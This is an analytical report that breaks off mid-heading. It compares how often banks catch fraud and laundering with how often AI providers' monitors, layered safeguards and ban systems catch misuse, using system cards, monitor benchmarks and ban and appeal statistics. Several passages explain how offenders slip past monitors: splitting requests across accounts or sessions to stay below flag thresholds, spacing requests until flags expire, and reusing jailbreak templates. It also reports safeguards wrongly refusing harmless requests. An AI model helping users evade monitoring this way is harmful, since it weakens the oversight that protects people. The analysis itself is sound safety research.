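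Banks can interrupt some scams much more easily than others. If a criminal poses as a customer's solicitor and supplies new account details, the bank can compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It can also warn customers that no real bank would ask them to move money to a "safe account". Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £56 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes much of the fall to warnings and public campaigns.

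In an investment scam, by contrast, the victim knows the name of the company they are paying and thinks it is genuine, so a name check doesn't help. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025 to £221.5 million, the highest ever. Victims often start with small payments that look normal. Romance scam victims made an average of almost ten payments each, and it can take them years to realise what happened. Some of the losses banks recorded in 2025 therefore came from scams that began much earlier.

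### What would have happened otherwise?

A loss is money that left an account. A "prevented" loss is an estimate of what would have left if the bank had done nothing, and UK Finance's report doesn't define the term. To treat £1.68 billion as money saved, we have to assume that:

- the payments the banks blocked were really fraudulent;
- they would otherwise have gone through for the full amount;
- repeated attempts with the same card were separate thefts;
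- the thieves didn't get the money another way.

The third assumption can change the result considerably. Suppose a thief with a stolen card tries to buy a £500 phone from four shops, and the bank declines every attempt. The thief then spends £100 at a fifth shop before the bank cancels the card. If the bank counts every declined attempt, it prevented £2,000 of fraud and lost £100, a prevention rate of 95%. If it counts the phone once, the rate is 83%.

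Such totals can be unstable. Banks reported preventing £551 million of cheque fraud in 2019, £12 million in 2023 and £107 million in 2025. A forger can write any amount on a fake cheque, so a few absurdly large ones could add millions to the total, even if nobody would have paid them.

Still, the overall rate is fairly robust to overcounting. Even if half of the £1.68 billion was false alarms, repeated attempts or payments that would have failed anyway, banks would have prevented 54% of unauthorised fraud. The loss figures are also fairly reliable, since most people notice when a stranger spends their money. Displacement is harder to allow for. If a bank declines a stolen card and the thief then uses another one, the first bank has prevented a loss even though the thief still gets the money.

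Britain's rules on refunding scam victims raise the same question about what would have happened without them. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money within the UK. An independent evaluation published by the payments regulator in July 2026 found that the policy had reduced fraud losses in its first year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73 million. Yet UK Finance recorded £92 million more in losses from payments that victims had authorised in 2025 than in 2024.

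UK Finance's figures include payments the rules don't cover, such as international transfers, which may explain part of the difference. But losses through Faster Payments, the main domestic system covered by the rules, also rose by £77 million. Both findings could be true if losses would have risen even more without the policy, or if the losses recorded in 2025 included scams from earlier years. Refunds may also have led more victims to report scams, which would raise recorded losses even if fraud didn't increase.

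### Money laundering

Banks have to look for signs of money laundering and report them. Nobody publishes a good catch rate for this, so the usual substitute is the share of criminal income that authorities seize.

Europol estimated that EU authorities froze €2.4 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, or 2.2% of illegal markets worth €110 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. They ultimately confiscated half of that, or 1.1%. A later estimate, in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, puts seizures at 2.2% to 4.4% of income from nine criminal markets. Mondaq's *Europol's first financial and economic crime threat assessment* puts the share that authorities recover at less than 2%.

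Worldwide estimates are even lower. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of laundered money, and probably around 0.2%. The researcher Ronald Pol concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances.

All of these estimates divide the amount seized by total criminal income, and both numbers are poorly known. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* notes that most member states don't collect figures on seizures centrally. Researchers have to estimate criminal income indirectly. For example, they can estimate the size of a drug market by multiplying the number of users by how much each one buys and the price they pay. If all three inputs are 30% too low, the market is really 2.9 times as large as the estimate.

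Europol later put criminal income between €92 billion and €188 billion, and said even the higher figure is certainly too low. Both ends of the range imply seizures of about €4.1 billion a year, up from €2.4 billion in the earlier estimate. Authorities seem to be seizing much more than they used to, but because total criminal income is so uncertain, we can't tell whether they are seizing a larger share.

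It is also unclear how much of the income anyone could seize. A drug dealer has to pay suppliers and couriers, and spends some of the rest on living. If half of the €110 billion had gone to these costs before anyone tried to launder it, the 2.2% would become 4.4% of what remained.

None of these corrections would bring the rate close to 70%. But seizures come at the end of a long process, so comparing them with blocked card payments makes the banks' monitoring look worse than it is. Suppose banks flag 30% of laundered money, and the police investigate a fifth of that and seize 35% of the money they investigate. The police then seize 2.1% of all laundered money, even though the banks flagged 30%. Banks can also close a launderer's account without anyone seizing money. According to UK Finance, its members disrupted 12,438 money mules (people who let criminals move money through their accounts)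 in 2025.

### Why the rates differ so much

| | Who reports a miss? | How soon? | What does a wrong block cost? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Recipients, unless it fools them | Minutes to days | Little; the message is in the spam folder | Over 99.9% of messages (Google's claim) |
| Unauthorised payments | The account holder | Days to weeks | A declined purchase, often quickly fixed | 70% of money (UK Finance) |
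| Authorised payments | The victim, after realising | Days to years | A delayed payment that the customer insists on | Unknown |
| Money laundering | Usually nobody | Months or years, if ever | Possibly a frozen account | About 2–4% of criminal income seized (Europol) |

Complaints matter most, and British data allow a fairly clean comparison. The same banks, serving the same customers, can calculate a catch rate for unauthorised fraud but publish none for scams. Customers quickly report a payment they didn't make, while a scam victim may defend the payment when the bank questions it. In money laundering, the customer is often the offender and so has good reason to keep quiet. The bank reports its suspicions to the authorities but seldom learns whether it was right, so it has few confirmed outcomes to improve its software with.

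Speed matters because criminals change their methods. Suppose a fraud method works for L days, criminals use it equally often each day, and a bank can block it completely once the first reports arrive after d days. The share that the bank catches is:

Share caught = (L − d) / L, or zero if d is larger than L

If criminals use a fraud method for 30 days, a bank that hears about it after one day catches 97% of the fraud, one that hears after nine days catches 70%, and one that hears after a month catches none. Real systems do better because they can recognise a new method that resembles an old one, but a defender who learns about a method years later is training on something criminals may have abandoned.

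A spammer has to send huge numbers of similar messages, so one recipient's complaint can help Google block thousands of others, even if they aren't identical. According to Security Affairs, 63% of the threats that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so Google has to look for features that persist when the file or the wording changes. A scammer who spends three months talking to one victim leaves much less of a pattern to find.

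The harm done by each kind of mistake determines how sure a defender should be before blocking something. If a missed violation does harm H and a wrong block does harm C, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above C / (C + H). Suppose a missed fraud costs £100. If annoying a customer with a wrong block is as bad as losing £1, the bank should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being fraud. If it is as bad as losing £50, the threshold rises to 33%. At £1,900 it is 95%, the precision Facebook required before deleting posts automatically.

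Banks often use challenges such as passcode requests because they take an honest customer only a few seconds. A bank can send one on weak evidence of fraud and decline the payment only if the customer fails the check. This works well against a thief who has only the card details. Some criminals now get around it by persuading customers to read out their passcodes, and a customer who believes an investment scam will enter the code willingly.

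## What do AI providers' tests and enforcement reports show?

An AI provider rarely hears from the victims of misuse, so it can't count the cases it misses the way a bank counts disputed payments. The public evidence comes from tests, in which developers or researchers run a monitor on examples with known labels, and from reports on the accounts providers have banned. In the tests, monitors usually flag 70% to 96% of the violations, but the examples differ so much between tests that the same model can score 94% on one and 10% on another.

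### OpenAI's test of its biology monitors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is more than a year old, but it gives both recall and precision and explains what OpenAI tested on. A system card is a developer's safety report, published with a new model. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run code on its own. OpenAI gave it a two-stage check like GPT-6 Astra's, with a fast classifier for biology and a slower monitor.

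OpenAI tested the fast classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with automatic labels marking what was biology. It chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of the biology. The classifier found 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology.

OpenAI tested the slower monitor on harder examples: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor flagged 83.8% of the dangerous examples. Its precision was 64.7%, so about one flag in three was a mistake, but OpenAI accepted more mistakes in order to catch more dangerous examples.

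The system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. If the two stages' misses are independent, their estimated combined recall is 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.80, or 80%. The estimate changes little without that assumption. The system misses 16.2% if the monitor would also have missed everything the classifier misses, and 20.2% if the two never miss the same item. The combined recall is therefore between about 80% and 84%, as long as both scores hold for real dangerous conversations.

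These scores may not hold for real misuse. "Biology" includes school homework and vaccine research, so the classifier's 96% across the whole subject may not apply to the tiny part that is dangerous. The monitor's 83.8% comes from examples OpenAI picked because they were hard, so the monitor should do better on blunt requests, but it may do worse on a kind of attack OpenAI hasn't seen. The 80% is best read as a rough score on difficult cases the company already knew about.

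### When several safeguards miss the same request

The monitors are a second safeguard after the model's own refusals. OpenAI also tested the model alone on prompts from red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, who all had doctorates relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts. At that rate, it would answer 121 of 1,000 such prompts unsafely. If the monitors blocked 80% of those answers, about 24 would get through. The whole system would then stop 97.6% of the requests if refusals count as catches, but only 80% of the misuse that got past the model.

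In this calculation, the independence assumption matters a great deal. Any one layer can stop a harmful answer, so the only answers that get through are the ones that every layer misses. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

Share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If ρ is zero, 24 of the 1,000 requests get through. If it is 0.3, which is an assumption, about 63 do.

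*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested for this kind of overlap by running an automated attack against seven safeguards, one at a time, using 100 harmful requests and two open models from 2023. Most of the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But when the researchers ran the attack repeatedly against a model with no safeguards, the successes overlapped about as much. Most of the shared failures occurred because a model answers some harmful requests more readily than others.

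Combining the safeguards' separate scores still underestimated how often attacks on the complete set succeeded, wherever the data were precise enough to tell. The complete set also wrongly refused 83% of the harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate scores.

These were small models, and most of the safeguards barely slowed the attack, so the numbers won't apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI also trains its models' refusals separately from its monitors so that they make different mistakes. That should reduce the number of harmful requests that both miss, but a harmful request that looks innocent will be hard for both to recognize.

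### What the 2026 system cards add

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of models released that July, of which Sol is the most capable. Pignati (2026), who works for the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, reports in *GPT-5.6 Security* that the preview version of the card listed the monitors' overall recall as 94.8% for biology but only 81.6% for cyber. OpenAI also reports an "early" recall of 93.5% on key prompts that red teamers wrote while attempting six tasks that stand in for developing new biological threats.

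OpenAI tested its monitor for GPT-6 Astra on borderline or high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in practice. Real conversations make the test more realistic, but investigators can contribute only misuse that somebody noticed, so a high score doesn't measure how much has gone unnoticed.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, got a lower figure. It sent Astra and its safeguards a mix of harmless requests and requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%, compared with 99% for Sol). Some of the 17.1% of harmful requests that Astra answered may be less serious than others, since SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers can vary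 a lot in risk.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI tested how often its models, without any monitors, respond safely to requests in its most severe biology category:

| Test set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of synthetic, red-team and real prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Prompts that automated attackers wrote to beat earlier models | 10.3% | 98.2% |

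Sol's 94.3% is closer to the share of harmful requests it handles safely when people ask more or less directly, and its 10.3% is closer to the share when they use an attack that already works. Sol would handle 86% of all harmful requests safely if a tenth of them used such an attack, and 52% if half did. A provider's catch rate can therefore drop quickly when a working attack spreads, and rise again when the provider fixes the weakness.

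Some of OpenAI's figures can be mistaken for catch rates. The GPT-5.6 card states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If all of that activity was misuse, and neither the rules nor the amount of misuse had changed, the old safeguards would have caught about 10% at most, because the new ones can't catch more than 100%. More likely, OpenAI now blocks a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. It calls its new approach more conservative and acknowledges that it causes friction for legitimate users.

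The card also estimates how common rule-breaking replies are, which is closer to what we need because it includes replies no monitor would flag. OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment, and about 70 of every 100,000 its rules on sexual content. If OpenAI also ran its monitors on this sample, it could calculate what share of the rule-breaking replies the monitors catch.

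Such a calculation would have weaknesses:

- The sample includes only users who let OpenAI train on their conversations, and a careful offender can decline.
- If the labelling system wrongly marks just one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000, more than the entire harassment estimate.
- Some bad replies don't involve misuse. For example, a bad reply to someone in a mental health crisis also breaks OpenAI's rules, although that person has done nothing wrong.

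### Monitoring long sessions

OpenAI expects that anyone who wants serious help with a cyberattack will need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. A monitor therefore has to find harmful steps within long sessions that may look mostly harmless.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads the internal activations of a model called Beam as it works. Their company, Reflection AI, makes Beam. They compared the monitor with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model they instructed to judge the text of each session.

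Their test set had 6,282 sessions. About half came from deployed systems, a third from an automated red-teaming programme, and the rest from two data vendors. A language model had labelled the passages in each session, and 45% of the sessions contained something harmful. The researchers tuned each monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate set, and then repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

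| | Beam monitor, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Beam monitor, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% limit, the Beam monitor leads the text monitor by 20 percentage points if we count passages but by less than two if we count sessions. To interrupt a harmful step, a provider needs to find the right passage. If it only wants to know which accounts to investigate, it can work with sessions, where the text monitor is nearly as good at that limit.

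A 5% limit would be far too loose for most large services, and even a 1% limit produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful. At the 1% limit, the Beam monitor would flag 802 harmful sessions and about 9,800 harmless ones, so only 8% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. Ordinary traffic may be easier to classify, though. At the same setting, the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. If all harmless traffic were like that, 47% of the flagged sessions would be harmful.

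Real misuse was harder to detect than synthetic misuse. At the 1% limit, the monitor flagged 92.1% of the harmful sessions from the red-teaming programme but only 72.7% of those from deployed systems. Recall figures from purely synthetic tests may therefore be too high.

The researchers also replayed attacks by an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. The agent had got past Beam's existing safeguards in 8.27% of its attempts. With the monitor at the 5% setting, only 0.56% of attempts got past the safeguards and also went unflagged, so the monitor caught about 93% of the successful attacks. The result is weaker when counted by harmful goal, because the agent had achieved 77 of its 88 goals at least once, and for 16 of those the monitor missed at least one success. The agent also had no chance to adapt to the monitor the way a determined offender would.

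Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 synthetic conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and on 583 harmless synthetic conversations. Most of the monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful conversations when allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless ones.

The monitors were much worse at timing. The researchers checked whether the first flag came after the AI's first harmful step but before it completed the user's goal. Across the main monitors they compared, this happened in only 14% to 50% of harmful conversations, mostly because the monitors had flagged something earlier. An early flag can prevent harm, but the provider has to act on weaker evidence. Alfano and colleagues had more trouble with late flags. Even at the 5% limit, the Beam monitor's first alert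 came after the first harmful passage in 28% of harmful sessions.

Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the AI had refused to take the first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the AI did nothing harmful. The flags can still help a provider identify offenders, since the user did ask for harmful help.

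A monitor that detected one threat well didn't necessarily detect another. One monitor flagged 96% of the split-up requests but did little better than chance at detecting prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the AI reads. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

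### From a flag to a ban

A flagged message doesn't always lead to a ban. With Astra, OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to a more thorough automated review, and some of them to human reviewers. The share of offenders who lose their accounts can therefore be much lower than the monitor's recall.

OpenAI tested this process before it released ChatGPT agent. It sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system, which queued every active red teamer for high-risk human review, and staff then banned all their accounts. This was in effect a planted test, in which a provider sends known violations through its enforcement system to see whether the system catches them.

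OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts the trial involved, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The company's biosafety red team had 16 members. If the trial covered 16 accounts, a process that catches only 83% of such accounts would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Red teamers are also unusually easy to spot, because they spend hours trying to get dangerous answers and have no reason to hide from the reviewers. The trial shows that the process can work from start to finish, but not how often it catches someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

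### What 11.4 million bans tell us

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, it banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many violating accounts it missed, so these figures don't show what share it caught.

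The numerator also combines bans for misuse with bans for breaching Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms or its country rules. If Anthropic had banned 300,000 accounts for misuse in each of the last two half-years and the rest for other reasons, total bans would still have grown eightfold, with no increase in the misuse it caught.

The number of bans can even fall when enforcement improves. For example, an offender might use a script to open 10,000 accounts, all of which the provider later bans. If the provider then makes it harder to sign up, the offender might open only 100 accounts. The provider would then ban 99% fewer accounts even if it caught all 100, although it would be better protected.

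A single business account may serve thousands of people through a company's app. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. A count of banned accounts may leave out such actions.

### Why appeals do not measure precision

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and granted about 10.6% of them, reversing 42,000 bans. The reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans.

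These figures are compatible with a wide range of precision. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, 99.6% of the bans were correct. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, only 89% were correct. The true figure could fall outside this range, because reviewers can reject valid appeals or reinstate users who broke the rules. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous year.

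People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who loses an account. Someone with a thousand fake accounts can open new ones more easily than appeal every ban, while a customer who relies on Claude for work has a good reason to appeal. An innocent person who was only trying it out may switch to another chatbot instead. To measure precision properly, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all its bans.

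Appeals also can't help measure recall. An offender whom Anthropic never caught has nothing to appeal.

### Known and new child abuse material

Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Anthropic breaks down its reports by how it found the material.

| How Anthropic found it, January–June 2026 | Reports | Share (derived) |
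|---|---|---|
| Match with known material | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Not itemised | 254 | 2% |

Anthropic uses hash matching to find known material. This compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with the fingerprints of images and videos that others have already identified. It works well for known files but can't detect new images, so for those Anthropic uses a classifier that judges the content itself.

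We can't tell from the breakdown how much of the uploaded material was new, because the two methods probably miss different shares. Suppose hash matching finds 99% of the known material. The same numbers of reports could then mean that the classifier finds half of the new material and Anthropic catches 87% of both kinds together, or that the classifier finds only a tenth and Anthropic catches 44%.

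Hash matching relies on a list of violations that someone else has confirmed. AI providers have no such list for most other misuse, such as a scammer's friendly messages, so the large number of hash matches is weak evidence of how well they detect fraud or hacking.

### What we can learn from individual cases

Threat reports sometimes include details that ban counts leave out, such as how a provider learned of an operation or how long it ran. For example, a provider learned of the Cambodian scam network through a tip from WhatsApp, and thieves used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks.

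These cases don't show how long misuse typically lasts, since providers can only write about operations they found. If ten operations start on the same day, and a provider finds five of them after two weeks and never finds the others, its reports will show an average detection time of two weeks. If better methods meant it had also found two of the others after 26 weeks, the average would be almost nine weeks, and the provider would appear slower despite catching more operations. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned has the same limitation, because it leaves out the offenders Anthropic missed.

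Reports of returning offenders are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's report that a probably Russian influence operation had come back showed that earlier enforcement hadn't stopped the group for good, but also that OpenAI could recognise the group when it returned. A provider that reports no returning offenders may have kept them all out or failed to recognise them.

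## How does catching single messages turn into stopping an offender?

A classifier that flags only one harmful message in 20 can still find most offenders, because many of them send dozens of messages and each one is another chance to catch them. How many it finds depends on whether it misses messages at random or repeatedly misses messages from the same people.

### How the chances add up

Let r be the chance that the classifier flags any one harmful message. If that chance is the same for every message, whatever happened to the earlier ones, the classifier misses all of an offender's n messages with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. So:

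Chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each harmful message has a 5% chance (r) of being flagged and the offender sends 50, the chance of at least one flag is 92%. On average, the first flag comes on message 1/r, here the 20th. The 5% is an assumption, far below the recall developers report in most of their tests.

Offenders who send few harmful messages are much harder to find. The same classifier would flag 40% of those who send ten and 14% of those who send three. To flag 92% of those who send three, it would need to catch about 57% of harmful messages.

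*Ex Machina* (2016) used a classifier to find personal attacks in Wikipedia editors' comments from 2015, and estimated that 11.1% of attacks led to a block within seven days. If every attack carried that risk independently, moderators would block about 90% of people who made 20 attacks, but only 38% of those who made four. The actual chance of a warning or block also rose with the number of attacks, but the most frequent attackers did only a small part of the damage. The 34 users who made more than 20 attacks were responsible for almost 9% of the total, while almost 80% came from people who made fewer than five.

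### When the same people keep slipping through

The 92% figure is too high if some offenders are consistently harder to detect than others. In an extreme case, the classifier never flags 70% of offenders and flags one message in six from the other 30%. Its average recall is still 5% per message (0.3 × 1/6). After 50 messages from each offender, it has flagged almost everyone in the smaller group, which is only about 30% of all offenders, and further messages would barely raise that share.

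The table compares this case with two others. All three are invented, and all have an average recall of 5%.

| How recall varies between offenders | Flagged after 10 messages | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1% for half, 9% for the other half | 35% | 69% | 93% |
| Zero for 70%, one in six for 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |

Variation between offenders always lowers the share of them that the classifier finds, because many of its flags fall on people it has already flagged. A test that reports only average recall per message doesn't show which of these three cases applies.

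There are good reasons to expect such variation. A skilled offender makes every request look harmless. *Magnet* (2026) found that checks on single sessions fail when a user spreads a harmful project over many sessions. A classifier that handles Bengali badly will also miss most of what a scammer writes in Bengali, however many messages the scammer sends.

Offenders also copy each other's methods. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined abusive messages and jailbreak attempts in chatbot logs. Of the messages its detectors flagged, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier flagged message, and one jailbreak template appeared 191 times. These figures don't show how often missed messages repeat. But a classifier that misses a popular template will miss it for everyone who pastes it in. Once the provider learns about the template, it can catch everyone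 who does.

### How many flags should lead to a ban?

A single flag is weak evidence, so a provider may wait for several before closing an account. The next example uses assumed numbers and treats flags as independent. In it, 1,000 offenders each send 50 harmful messages, and the classifier flags 5% of them. Another 100,000 innocent heavy users each send 2,000 messages, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of those messages.

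| Flags needed for a ban | Offenders banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 923 | about 18,100 | 5% |
| 2 | 721 | about 1,750 | 29% |
| 3 | 459 | about 115 | 80% |
| 4 | 240 | about 6 | 98% |

Requiring three flags for a ban instead of one prevents more than 99% of the wrongful bans, but half of the offenders who would have been banned after one flag keep their accounts. When four flags are required, almost every ban is correct, but three quarters of the offenders are still active.

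False flags cluster too. Suppose half of them fall on just 1% of the innocent users, who work in computer security and write about attacks all day. Each of these 1,000 people then collects ten flags on average, so a four-flag rule bans nearly all of them. Wrongful bans rise from about six to about 990, although the total number of false flags hasn't changed. Requiring more flags protects people who are flagged once or twice by chance, but it does little for people whose honest work looks like misuse, so a human reviewer has to consider what the flags are about.

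Flags also need an expiry date. If the innocent users in the example each send 2,000 messages a month, each will collect three false flags in 15 months on average, and a three-flag rule with no time limit will eventually ban most of them. But if flags expire after a month, a patient offender can spread out harmful requests to avoid a ban.

Outsiders can't see how AI providers set these thresholds. Anthropic granted about 3% of ban appeals in the second half of 2025 (1,700 of 52,000) and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. A lower threshold for bans could explain the rise, but so could a change in who appeals.

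### How much harm happens before the ban?

If a provider flags 5% of harmful messages and an offender plans to send 200, blocking each flagged message would stop only about ten. Banning the offender immediately after the first flag would stop about 180, provided they don't come back.

Bans are rarely that fast, because the provider may wait for more flags and then for a reviewer. If a ban requires k flags, the offender sends m harmful messages a day, and review takes d days, then on average:

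Harmful messages sent before the ban = k/r + m × d

This assumes that the offender keeps going long enough to collect the k flags. With three flags, 5% recall and a three-day review, someone who sends two harmful messages a day will send 66 before the ban. Sixty of those come before the third flag, so improving the classifier would limit the harm most. An automated operation that sends 1,000 a day will send 3,060, nearly all of them while the case waits for review. Doubling the classifier's recall would prevent only 30 of those messages, while cutting the review time from three days to three hours would prevent almost 2,900.

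Slow review can still stop an offender if the harm takes long enough to carry out. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it expected that anyone using it to develop a biological weapon would have to keep probing for weeks or months, so it argued that later review and bans could stop the misuse before it led to severe harm. The argument depends on that time estimate, and it wouldn't work for a cyberattack that is over within hours.

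### Offenders who come back

A ban stops one account, but its owner may open another. The best public data on ban evasion again come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) covers 8,551 cases in which moderators banned someone, then banned them again after they returned under a new name.

| Median on Wikipedia | Time active | Edits |
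|---|---|---|
| Banned users who did not evade the ban | 4 hours | 3 |
| Ban evaders, first account | 18 days | 15 |
| Ban evaders, second account | 3.5 days | 6 |

The people who came back had been harder to catch. They swore less, chose less offensive usernames and left more time between edits. Differences like these between people make the simple formula too optimistic.

Ban evaders typically returned after about five days. Moderators usually caught the second account sooner than the first, but 31.8% of the second accounts lasted longer. The evaders behind those accounts tended to choose usernames less like their old ones and to cut down on swearing, so some offenders seem to become harder to detect after a ban.

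If an offender's accounts last A days and each replacement takes G days to appear, the offender has a working account for this share of the time:

Share of time active = A / (A + G)

For the typical Wikipedia evader, the result is 3.5 / (3.5 + 4.8), or 42%, so the ban took away more than half of the person's active time. But evaders edited about twice as fast on their second account, so over the whole cycle they made only about 14% fewer edits per day than before the first ban. This estimate is rough because it combines medians and assumes later accounts resemble the second one. Some people stayed away for months or years, so the average reduction was probably larger.

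The data leave out evaders who were never identified. Niverthi and colleagues cite official figures from Reddit showing that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders.

Many offenders stop after they are caught, or at least don't get caught again. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia contributors after their first temporary block, for offences such as harassment and edit wars. Moderators blocked 15.4% of them again within a week and 38.5% within six months. Longer blocks didn't reduce reoffending. These contributors were established members of the community whose rules they broke. Professional scammers lose income when they stop, so they probably return more often.

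A well-organised group may not need any time to return after a ban. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts, so G in the formula was close to zero.

### From accounts to people

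Offenders can also spread their messages across several accounts to stay below a ban threshold. In the earlier example, with 5% recall and a three-flag rule, an offender who sends 50 harmful messages from one account has a 46% chance of being banned. If the offender instead sends ten messages from each of five accounts, the chance that the provider bans any of them is less than 6%. The classifier flags the same number of messages on average, but a single account rarely gets three flags.

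Real operations spread their traffic far more widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which an ordinary user could easily send.

If the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, it can add up their flags, and the chance of catching the offender in the example goes back to 46%. A shared payment card, device, internet address or verified identity can link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies, partly through shared payment methods, matching internet addresses and coordinated timing. The number of offenders therefore depends on whether one counts accounts or the organisations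 behind them.

A provider has to link accounts very reliably to shut an offender out completely. Suppose it has caught one of an offender's ten accounts and has an 80% chance of linking each of the others to it. If those chances are independent, it will find all nine only 13% of the time, and the offender will keep at least one working account the other 87% of the time.

Banning every account that shares an offender's internet address could cut off innocent people across a whole office or student residence, because people in the same building can have the same address. Providers can also link accounts by behaviour. Niverthi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise returning offenders from their first three edits, using features such as which pages they edited and how they wrote. Given one returning offender and one innocent newcomer, it would rate the offender as more suspicious about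 85% of the time. That is useful for deciding which accounts to review first, but far too weak for automatic bans when nearly all newcomers are innocent.

Payment and identity checks can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen Claude keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Linking those accounts by payment card would have led to the people whose keys were stolen.

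Anthropic can ask suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. This should make it harder for one person to run thousands of accounts, but criminals have already bypassed such checks elsewhere. One group sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details to the real one. After the victims completed the genuine identity check, the criminals took over the verified session.

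## What share of AI misuse is plausibly caught?

An AI provider probably catches most people who upload known child abuse images, but it might catch anywhere from 6% to 53% of the scammers who use its models. Nobody has published a measurement of either share. These estimates multiply four smaller shares, each of which has at least some evidence behind it:

Share of offenders stopped = V × F × A × S

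- V (visible) is the share of offenders whose misuse the provider can monitor.
- F (flagged) is the share of those offenders that its systems or staff flag.
- A (acted on) is the share of flagged offenders whose accounts it restricts or closes.
- S (stopped) is the share of those who then stop misusing its models.

The catch rate is the product of the first three shares. If they are 80%, 60% and 50%, the provider catches 24% of offenders. If half of those stay away after losing their accounts, the provider stops 12% of offenders, even though each of the four shares is at least 50%.

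The multiplication is exact if each share covers only the offenders who reached that step. The result can be wrong if the shares come from different groups, such as a monitor's recall on consumer chats and the ban rate for business accounts.

The estimate covers misuse of one provider's models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026) points out that provider logs don't record any use of models that attackers download and run themselves. If half of all attackers who use AI ran their own models, and providers caught 24% of the other half, they would catch 12% of all attackers who use AI.

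### What the provider can't see

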